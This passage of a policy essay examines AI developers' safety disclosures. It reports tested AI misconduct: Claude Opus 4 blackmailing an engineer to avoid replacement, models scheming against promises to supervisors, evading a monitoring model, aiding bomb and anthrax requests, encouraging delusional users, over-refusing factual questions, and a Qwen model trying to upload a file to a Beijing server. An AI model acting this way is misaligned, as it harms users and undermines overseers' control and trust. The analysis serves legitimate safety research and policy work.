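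The list shows only the latest date for each card, so a date after launch doesn't prove that the card was late. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*). The list gives 13 October for its card, but there may have been an earlier version. A card published on launch day is also not necessarily a full report. The cards only summarise results, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* refers readers to separate safety reports for the full results.

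The campaign may have contributed to this improvement, but legal requirements are at least as likely a cause. European rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model.

### Pressure from OpenAI's own staff

A dispute at OpenAI a year earlier produced a much faster response. On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed, and employees who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, had expected to give up most of his family's wealth. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed by the equity clause and that the company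 had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

Within a week OpenAI was telling former employees it would not hold them to the terms. It later published its whistleblowing policy, and in July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only company in its index to have published such a policy in full.

OpenAI's former employees had advantages that Google's critics lacked. They could produce the contracts, so the facts were hard to dispute. OpenAI also competes for a small pool of researchers, any of whom might later want to leave, so the story probably threatened its recruitment. But the employees won only the freedom to speak. Dropping the clause made it harder for OpenAI to hide a bad test result but did not oblige it to publish any results.

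### Why some demands succeed

In both cases the critics named one company and asked for something that anyone could check. Critics need not target the worst offender. xAI took even longer than Google to publish a model card for Grok 4 that summer, but Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group had concentrated on Google because it was close by. Google's relatively good reputation may also have made the accusation more newsworthy.

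A company has reason to give in to public pressure when it would lose more by resisting than by complying. This helped animal-welfare groups campaign against caged eggs, since a food company can work out fairly precisely what it will pay to change one ingredient. Publishing a model card a few weeks early is also inexpensive. Holding a model back until a government institute has tested it could lose a developer its lead over a competitor, and nobody can predict how much that lead would be worth. Public pressure should therefore get developers to publish documents more often than it gets them to delay releases, which fits what Google conceded.

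Vague promises make it harder to pressure a developer. Neither the White House pledge nor the Seoul pledge set a deadline for safety reports, so Google could deny breaking its word even though everyone agreed that the model card was late. A launch-day deadline would make it clear whether a developer had broken its promise, but it could also lead safety staff to rush their tests, and an extra month might produce a better report. However, a report published a month after launch leaves outsiders unsure whether the developer tested the model before releasing it.

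Google's critics were better at noticing that its report was late than what had changed in it, as the theory would suggest. Neither Nolan's August article nor TIME's mentions that Google had revised its safety scores or that the model had reached the alert threshold for hacking.

Developers also release models faster than campaigners can respond. PauseAI's letter appeared five months after the release it complained about. In the summer of 2026, the cards for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash came out 20 days apart. Few newspapers will examine a new card every three weeks, or report on a late card from a company that has been late before.

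### Reviewing the cards critically

Some people in AI safety want outsiders to review every system card the way a demanding referee reviews a scientific paper. Reviewers would check whether each conclusion follows from the results, whether its assumptions are realistic, and whether a good score might have another explanation, such as the model recognising that it was being tested. They could send each section to the people who designed the test it describes, and publish objections while the model is still new. If a developer relied on private evidence, reviewers would press it to show that evidence to a trusted third party.

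Supporters of the idea expect cards to get worse without this scrutiny. As models become more dangerous, developers have a stronger motive to play down the risk, because an honest card could bring government intervention. Developers may also test an earlier version of a model than the one they release, or leave the writing to AI systems that are barely good enough.

In its May card, Google wrote that outside testers had also examined the model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but that the card covered only Google's own tests. Google relied on the outside testers for all open-ended tests of chemical risks, so readers got no open-ended results on chemical weapons, although Google had disclosed the arrangement.

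The main objection is that reviewers can only criticise what a company has published. If the most open developer gets the harshest reviews and a silent one gets none, both learn to publish less. Harsh reviews of every published card, good or bad, also add to the fixed cost of publishing. In the simple disclosure model, raising that cost from 0.1 to 0.15 increases the share of developers that stay silent from 20 to 30 per cent.

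Reviewers can reduce this effect by comparing companies. If a developer admits to a mistake in training, the reviewer can criticise the mistake and name the competitors that have not disclosed whether they made it too. Reviewers should still rate a company that publishes a poor card above one that publishes nothing. Some critics think reviewers are already far too gentle, partly because many reviewers know and like people at these companies. Even these critics accept that pressure aimed mainly at the more open developers could backfire.

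Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts in *Attaching requirements to model releases* that system cards deserve so much attention. Greenblatt accepts that they are established but thinks other approaches are considerably better. Reviewers of the cards also have to work from the developer's own numbers. They can object that a conclusion goes too far, but they can't tell from the card alone whether Google's testers tried hard enough on the hacking challenges that Gemini failed.

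## Competition, candour and Anthropic's published test results

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, two months after Google had launched Gemini 2.5 Pro with no model card. Anthropic published a 120-page system card at the same time, and reported in it that the model, in one test, often tried to blackmail the engineer who was about to replace it. No law required Anthropic to run the test or report the result, so what followed is useful evidence of how a developer fares when it publishes bad news and its competitors don't.

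### The blackmail test

Anthropic's testers gave Claude Opus 4 fictional emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair, according to the passage of the card that software developer Simon Willison quotes in *Agentic Misalignment*. The testers also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals, according to eWeek's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced*.

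Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84 per cent of runs when the emails described the new system as sharing its values, and more often when they implied that the new system had different values. Earlier models attempted blackmail less often.

The 84 per cent figure applies only to this scenario. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the testers had framed the task around something like survival and removed the ethical options. The result shows that the model could choose blackmail under pressure, but gives little evidence of how often it would do so in an ordinary office.

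Anthropic later ran similar scenarios on 16 models, including some from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. *Agentic Misalignment*, its account of the study, appears in part in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). Models that would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes chose blackmail or helped with corporate espionage when that was necessary to reach their goals. Anthropic argued that the consistent results across developers pointed to a general risk from models that act on their own, rather than a quirk of one company's training. The company knew of no such case in real use.

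Anthropic had an interest in showing that its model was not unusual, and it designed the scenarios itself. But the other companies could easily have contested that claim by running similar tests on their own models.

### Who took the blame

The first headlines named only Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) appeared the day after the launch, and Willison was not surprised that the blackmail story drew so much media attention. These headlines gave readers no particular reason to think about other companies, whereas in the unravelling argument readers would have assumed that the silent companies' models were at least as bad.

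Some of the coverage also gave Anthropic credit. Fortune reported that Anthropic, unlike some other leading companies, had launched its models with a full safety report. Willison (2025), in *System Card*, called Anthropic's cards "always worth a look" and noted that this one was nearly three times as long as its predecessor. Anthropic attracted alarm over behaviour that its rivals' models shared, but these writers did not treat its decision to publish as a mistake.

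KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists a series of security incidents in 2026 involving several companies' AI models. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its AI had hacked the start-up Hugging Face. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. An incident involving Meta's model followed on 5 August. On 18 September, Google reported that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal had asked about it.

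By then nobody could present the problem as one developer's failing. Google also gained little by waiting, because the delay itself drew attention. The order of events suggests that a developer has less to fear from publishing once a competitor has done so, though it doesn't prove that one company's admission led to the next.

### How a threshold can discourage honest measurement

The blackmail result hurt Anthropic mainly through bad publicity, since it did not oblige the company to do anything. A finding about biological weapons could, because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it first published in 2023, required it to add safeguards when a model reached certain capability thresholds. Claude Opus 4 was the first model it released with the stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). At higher thresholds, the safeguards were so demanding that Anthropic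 might have had to stop developing or deploying models until it could put them in place.

A rule like this gives staff a reason to find that a model falls below the threshold. Suppose a company would lose 10 units if it treated a dangerous model as safe, and 1 unit in extra safeguards if it declared the threshold crossed. It does better to declare once it thinks the probability of danger is above 10 per cent. If declaring instead means a pause that loses it 8 units, it does better to declare only above 80 per cent. A team that puts the probability at 50 per cent would then report the same model as over the threshold in the first case and under it in the second.

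This can happen without anyone lying, because the evidence is often ambiguous. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these tests are not enough to show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

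Weak testing can also keep a score down. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It judged the risk of a seriously misleading score to be low. Anthropic keeps a log of these notices (Anthropic, 2026). Nothing suggests that the threshold caused the gaps in testing, but a company under pressure to report a low score would have little incentive to fix such gaps.

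### Karnofsky's account

Holden Karnofsky, who advised on the policy at Anthropic and led its 2026 rewrite, has described this pressure. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach two of the higher thresholds within about two years, one for chemical and biological weapons and the other for AI systems that greatly speed up AI research. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the necessary protections in that time without halting development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much.

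Declaring that either threshold had been crossed could therefore have severely damaged the company, and he thought it would have done the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that the safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

Karnofsky was arguing for a change he had promoted for about a year, and this account helps his case. The admission is still notable because it means people with a stake in the answer were judging ambiguous evidence on the public's behalf. Outsiders can't check his assurance that the judgements were reasonable.

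Karnofsky also thinks the policy worked well when its demands were achievable. The ASL-3 rules got many parts of Anthropic to cooperate on protections against jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. The company then published a report on those protections. Karnofsky recalls that when somebody proposed weakening one, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. The prospect of reporting influenced what the company did, although no pause was at stake.

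Anthropic had already begun to report on risks even when a model had not crossed a threshold. On 10 February 2026 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, one of its thresholds. But it warned that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. If the model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had dealt with the risk that its models might pursue goals of their own. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

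### What version 3.0 took away

Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund for the research organisation GovAI, compares the old and new versions in detail. The most important commitment Anthropic dropped was to pause if it could not keep risks at an acceptable level. Its commitment to protect model weights against theft by states became a recommendation for the whole industry.

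Anthropic also removed the threshold that it had found so hard to rule out its models having reached. The only remaining threshold for automated research is the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections and did not weaken any existing safeguard.

Anthropic gave three reasons: the science of testing was too weak to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, the American government had begun to favour competitiveness over safety rules, and no company could meet the highest requirements alone. It cited a report by the research institute RAND that judged the strictest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company added that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace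 of development.

The old commitment to pause always had an exception. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But the exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund point out that many people took the commitment as binding. Some critics recall Anthropic employees assuring them that it was.

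### What it added

Anthropic promised more reporting in place of the pause. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every model the public can use and any internal model that poses significant extra risk. Unlike a system card, a Risk Report has to assess the overall danger and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify it. Anthropic also promised to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from competitors' models.

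If Anthropic uses that comparison with competitors to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Staff with regular clearance receive the unredacted report, so many people inside the company can tell whether the public version is misleading. Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees raising safety concerns.

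Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. It reports on its progress but does not promise to delay a model if it misses a goal. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it completed one goal in October 2026, about three months early. The goal was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to find them. Anthropic set the goal and judged whether it had met it.

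Outside review is required only if a report covers a model above the new research threshold and Anthropic has removed information that an outside researcher would need to assess the risk. Reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic, would see an almost complete copy and publish their comments, including on whether the removals were reasonable. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave the Trust the power to request such a review.

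Anthropic has kept up the reporting so far. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers unreleased models as well as public ones. The report's section on limitations includes the possibility that models have stronger hidden capabilities, and recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes.

### Whether the exchange was a good one

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They noted that no other frontier developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. Karnofsky makes the related argument that honest reporting is easier when an unwelcome conclusion no longer triggers severe consequences for the company.

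That is plausible, but it makes the conclusion matter much less. A pause would show governments and the public that a developer took a danger seriously enough to lose money over it. Williams and Freund accept that reporting an unacceptable risk and then deploying anyway would not have the same effect. They also worry that Anthropic is still largely "grading its own homework", and that other companies may copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting.

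The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was angrier, arguing that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions (*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). In a second post he called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He also relayed another critic's point that it is worrying in itself if Anthropic does not trust itself to measure the capabilities that would trigger a pause. Risk Reports also depend on many of these measurements.

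Anthropic did slow down later that year, though no promise bound it to do so. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next one from November to January. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, he described the delays as costly and said that no particular safety problem had caused the six-week training delay. Anthropic chose when to pause and for how long, so the episode doesn't show what it would do if its tests found a serious danger at a less convenient time.

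### Waiting for a competitor to go first

OpenAI also allows its rules to depend on what others do. In the April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions. OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly admit the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the competitor's.

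Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. The obvious objection is that one careless release could lower standards elsewhere. The public admission makes it harder for OpenAI to lower its standards quietly, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met the other conditions, and the word "meaningfully" gives it wide discretion.

These clauses reduce the pressure to deny a dangerous finding by making it less damaging to the company. But they also give a company an incentive to exaggerate how dangerous its competitors are, or to argue that its own release adds little to an existing risk. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic's old exception would have created that second incentive.

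Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy makes some of its safety commitments depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case for safety. It will also delay if necessary to match its competitors' safety, provided it has strong evidence that all those with comparable models can make such a case. If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises only to make a significant effort to match it.

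Anthropic's commitment to match competitors depends on what they disclose. If a rival publishes nothing, Anthropic has no strong evidence that the rival is being careful and is free to proceed. Under OpenAI's clause, a rival that keeps its safeguards secret may look like one that has none. In both cases, one company's silence can weaken safety at another, and the silent company does not bear the harm.

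### The suspension of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government effectively took Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, off the market. The main primary source is Anthropic's statement, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. It described an export-control order that cited national security authorities and arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the two models inside or outside the United States.

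Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer to make sure it complied with the US order. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the government's use of export controls on AI (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

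Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company's understanding, quoted in NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models*, was that the government believed it had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, or bypass its safeguards. Nothing in that explanation suggests that the government was reacting to Anthropic's published test results, so it would be wrong to treat the suspension as a punishment for candour.

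Developers could still become more cautious about what they report. If evidence of one jailbreak can lead the government to order a product off sale the same day, a company that discovers a jailbreak has a strong reason to fix it quietly. This is another form of threshold pressure, but here the government decides the consequence and the company can't predict it.

### Evidence that candour pays

Supporters of openness argue that it earns a developer customers, recruits and the trust of regulators. A bank or hospital may prefer a supplier that describes its product's faults, and researchers who worry about AI may prefer an employer that lets them publish what they find. Regulators may believe a company that has admitted to problems before. A developer has to weigh these gains against the bad headlines, the staff time and the chance that a published admission will be used as evidence in court.

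Anthropic's commercial success is poor evidence that customers reward candour. On the day it published the blackmail result, it also released models that beat OpenAI's on a software engineering benchmark, according to Fortune. Customers who signed up afterwards may have wanted the better coding model and never read the system card. Better evidence would be contracts that require such reports, or buyers who turned down an equally capable model because its developer published nothing. IBM and other business suppliers got the top scores in the transparency index, which hints at such demand, though not for reports on the most dangerous models.

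There is less evidence about recruits. Mowshowitz's complaint that people had relied on Anthropic's promises suggests that the company's reputation for safety influenced some of their choices, possibly including where to work. But a promise to pause is different from a published test result. Karnofsky expected that a pause by Anthropic alone would probably help its competitors recruit and raise money.

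Anthropic says the principles behind its policy and similar ones helped to inform early AI rules. California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish safety frameworks. Karnofsky observes that governments find it much easier to require something companies already do. A developer that publishes early may therefore help set the standard its competitors have to meet.

This influence did not protect Anthropic from the federal government. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that on the day Anthropic released version 3.0, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei until the end of the week to relax the company's limits on military use of Claude. The export-control order followed in June. Neither dispute was about disclosure, but any goodwill that Anthropic's candour may have earned in Washington was not enough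 to prevent them.

Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its November pause (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), although Amodei had admitted that the delays were costly. The rise is some evidence against the assumption that shareholders will always punish a company for putting safety ahead of a launch. However, the company had been listed for only 11 days, and its value had already fallen from $2 trillion on the first day of trading to about $1.3 trillion, so the price had hardly settled. Investors were also responding to a delay and a promise of better security, not to a bad test result.

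## Rival developers testing each other's models

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and on 27 August each company published its findings. A competitor, rather than the developer, chose what to test and report.

### The terms of the exchange

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran the same tests on its own models for comparison.

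Each company tested the other's models through the public API, the interface programmers use to send requests to a model, so the tests excluded the extra instructions and filters in products such as ChatGPT. Each company also relaxed some of the safety filters on its own API that would have interrupted the tests. The models kept their refusal training, so the results fall somewhere between pre-mitigation and post-mitigation.

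In Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) explain that limited access kept them from using tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. They also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it did not work with their tools. The two companies showed each other their results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings.

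### Anthropic's findings on OpenAI's models

Anthropic had a version of Claude play the user in more than a thousand long conversations with each model, and another Claude model score the transcripts. The worst results concerned misuse. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with making bombs and planning terrorist attacks when their standing instructions encouraged them to cooperate, and a direct request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things, but it resisted more and often needed an elaborate pretext before it would help. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 were more cautious.

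In a separate set of tests, GPT-4.1 explained how to weaponise anthrax to a simulated user who claimed to be working on a government security assessment. OpenAI had released the model without a system card. The safety scores OpenAI published online already showed that GPT-4.1 was fairly easy to jailbreak, but Anthropic's report gave the public a much clearer idea of what the model would help with once jailbroken.

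OpenAI's reasoning models did better. Anthropic had to modify its blackmail scenario to run it on them, and in that version o3 chose blackmail in 9 per cent of runs and o4-mini in 1 per cent. These figures are therefore not comparable with the 84 per cent for Claude Opus 4. o3 refused harmless requests most often, in about 4 per cent of conversations, compared with less than 1 per cent for Sonnet 4.

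Some of the findings were unflattering to Anthropic. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were especially prone to encouraging simulated users who seemed delusional. They typically suggested getting help at first, then encouraged users who ignored the suggestion. The Claude models were also much better at carrying out a harmful side task without a monitoring model noticing, although Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the gap to test software that handicapped OpenAI's models.

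### OpenAI's findings on Claude

OpenAI (2025) found that Claude was good at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. In one test, users tried to trick the model into revealing a password it had to keep secret. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 all got perfect scores.

Claude did slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini on jailbreaks. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways, for example by translating it or encoding the text. Claude's main weakness was a very simple disguise, asking how people had done the harmful thing in the past. But when OpenAI's staff read the failures, they concluded that most of the gap between the two companies' reasoning models came from mistakes by the automatic grader. In one case, a landlord asked how to hide his prejudice against some tenants. Opus 4 answered with lawful criteria for choosing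 tenants, which the grader marked as a failure.

The models differed most in how they handled questions they might get wrong. OpenAI asked them factual questions without letting them search the web, and the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 per cent. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but it also made up more. On a second set of questions, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers, so they differed mainly in how often they guessed. Readers could draw opposite conclusions from these results, depending on whether they want a cautious model or a useful one.

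OpenAI also tested for scheming with 13 scenarios, developed with the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, and ran each 100 times. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then faced a situation where using it would give a much better result. o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least overall, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning on schemed more. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* puts the average rates below 25 per cent for all the models. OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

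### Why the scores do not rank the companies

Both reports warn against precise comparisons, partly because each company knew its own models better and had more access to them. The way the companies developed their tests also affects the scores. For OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions, people had searched for conversations that made particular OpenAI models misbehave, and OpenAI replayed those conversations to Claude. Suppose two models each fail on 10 per cent of all prompts, and their failures are unrelated. If testers keep only the prompts that defeated the first model, it will fail all of them and the second will fail about 10 per cent, although the two are equally robust. Claude's good score on this test is therefore weak evidence that it is better than OpenAI's models.

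Anthropic's blackmail scenario had the opposite bias, since its designers had Claude's known faults in mind. But Anthropic had also built its test software for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6 per cent of all transcripts, often announcing an action but not taking it. A model that can't use the tools may look safer than it is, because it fails to carry out the harmful plan.

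As the judge, Claude might also have favoured answers that resembled its own, even though it could not see which model it was scoring, except in rare cases where the model identified itself. Bowman and colleagues regard the absolute scores as meaningless because the scores depend on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts, but they think clear differences between models are generally real.

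The reports are much more useful for showing that a behaviour exists than for estimating how often customers will encounter it, which neither company was trying to measure. If GPT-4.1 explains how to weaponise anthrax even once, that is worth knowing.

### What rivals are good at finding, and why they might not say it

Few outsiders can test a frontier model as well as another frontier developer, which has staff who do this work every day, unpublished tests, and its own models for comparison. Another developer also looks for different problems. OpenAI found it useful that Anthropic had tested for things outside OpenAI's usual priorities, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing to the press. A competitor also has a commercial reason to look hard for faults.

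Developers have less commercial reason to publish a rival's faults when the testing is mutual. Suppose publishing a serious fault gains the tester 2 units of business and loses the tested company 3, because some of its customers go elsewhere. If both companies publish, each ends up 1 unit worse off than if neither had. In a single exchange, each would still do better to publish, whatever the other did. But if they expect to test each other again, or see each other's results in advance, each can threaten to retaliate, and both may become more lenient.

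Anthropic's report seems slightly generous to OpenAI in places. Its opening summary describes o3 and o4-mini as at least as well aligned as Claude overall, but the detailed results put o4-mini among the models that were worse in many respects. The summary also makes o3 an exception to the general problem of sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. Yet in one of the report's main examples, o3, instructed to emphasise empathy, accepts a cancer patient's increasingly implausible story that her doctor was poisoning her. These discrepancies may just be loose summarising, since the anthrax example reflected badly on OpenAI, and OpenAI was blunt about Claude's refusals.

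It was also easier for the companies to be candid because the tested models were older. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 in early August and used its report to say how much GPT-5 had improved. Anthropic likewise reported progress in Opus 4.1. Both companies could therefore describe the models with bad results as superseded, though many customers were presumably still using them.

A tester can also lose access. In early August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, accusing OpenAI's technical staff of breaking the terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, and nothing suggests that it cut off access because of OpenAI's test results. But a company that can withdraw access over a commercial dispute could also do so over an embarrassing report. OpenAI had also needed Anthropic's help with the filters.

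Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* called the exchange "a rare moment of collaboration", and it does not seem to have become routine. Bowman and colleagues welcomed the precedent but expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organising and require expertise with unfamiliar models. They thought publishing the tests themselves would reach more people. Anthropic soon released Petri, a free tool that uses AI agents to test other models. OpenAI wanted more standardised test software to make future exchanges easier, and saw a particular role for independent bodies such as the British and American government institutes.

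### Cohere's report on Qwen

A company doesn't need its rival's permission to test a model that anyone can download. In August 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a prototype for its next generation of models, according to The Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen launches Qwen3.8-Flash AI model with lower training costs*. On 26 October the Canadian developer Cohere announced that the model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing.

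Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. It then inspected the machine it was running on and tried to upload a test file to Alibaba's cloud storage. The attempt failed because Cohere's test environment had no internet connection. CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* reports that such attempts occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 of the model's actions. Cohere calculated that a service handling 10 million actions a week could see up to 100 attempts. This estimate assumes that the service's work resembles Cohere's tests.

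Cohere said it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. According to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026), Cohere's blog post said the behaviour could be a harmless remnant of training or a mechanism for contacting Alibaba. Outside researchers thought the first explanation much more likely. If Alibaba had trained the model in thousands of practice environments that saved files to Alibaba's cloud, the model could have learned to save files there by habit.

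Critics also objected to Cohere's method. Cohere gave the model the beginning of a network command and let it complete the rest, and the model sometimes filled in addresses of Alibaba's servers. This shows that the model has learned the addresses, but it is weak evidence of how often the model would contact them unprompted. Cohere replied that the model had made the original attempt without such help. It then published the raw records of its tests and, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*, a script for reproducing the behaviour.

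Cohere had more to gain from causing alarm than OpenAI or Anthropic did when they tested each other's models. It sells its own models to governments and businesses that want control over their data, and free Chinese models compete with them. A week earlier, the US Department of Homeland Security had ordered civilian agencies to remove products made by DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. In its post, Cohere called on governments to clarify whether such restrictions also cover Chinese models running on their own computers, though its co-founder Ivan Zhang said he was not asking for full regulation of those models (The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*). Cohere was also one of the White House signatories that had received no credit for publishing safety evaluations of their own models.

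Even so, its main claim is easier to check than most of the scores from the 2025 exchange. Anyone can download the model and run the script, and Alibaba can't revoke their access. Cohere also published within three days of the test, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic took several weeks. But that speed left Alibaba little time to investigate. Alibaba was not available when Reuters asked for comment outside business hours, and The Vanguard USA found no response from it in either Cohere's post or TechCrunch's report. Only Alibaba can say what was in the training environments, so outsiders can confirm the behaviour but not its cause.

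### Sharing findings in private

Rivals can also tell each other about dangers privately. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause severe harm. Secrecy is useful when one company finds a jailbreak that works on everyone's models, because the company can warn the others before attackers learn of it.

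But the agreement does little to make a developer's public reports more honest. Customers and legislators don't learn what members tell each other, and a company that has warned its competitors may feel it has done its duty. Alibaba and Cohere also aren't members, so neither could have used the agreement to deal with the Qwen finding.

The Forum has made little public about how members use the agreement. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that were training models on the outputs of the three companies' models, a practice known as distillation. All three had a commercial interest in stopping this, but they have less reason to share information about a fault that only their own model has.

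## California's disclosure law, SB 53, in its first year

Anthropic and OpenAI published system cards and tested each other's models voluntarily. California made part of this reporting compulsory on 1 January 2026, when the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect. State senator Scott Wiener wrote the law after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 53 follows the "trust but verify" approach that Bommasani and colleagues had recommended to the governor.

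SB 53 requires large developers to write and publish their own rules for managing catastrophic risk, but sets almost no safety standards itself. The state can seek a fine if a company breaks its rules or misdescribes how it follows them.

### Which companies and which dangers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has much heavier duties.

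The threshold is a fixed number that doesn't depend on how a model compares with others, so it is harder for developers to use the excuse OpenAI gave for GPT-4.1. But usually only the developer knows how much computing power it used, and a capable model can fall below the threshold, especially if the developer distilled it from a larger one.

Most of the law deals only with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

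Read literally, the definition leaves out a cyberattack that a human hacker directs with a model's help, however much damage it does. It also leaves out harms that happen to one person at a time. Anthropic and OpenAI found models that encouraged delusional users, but SB 53 would not require either company to publish those findings.

### What the public gets

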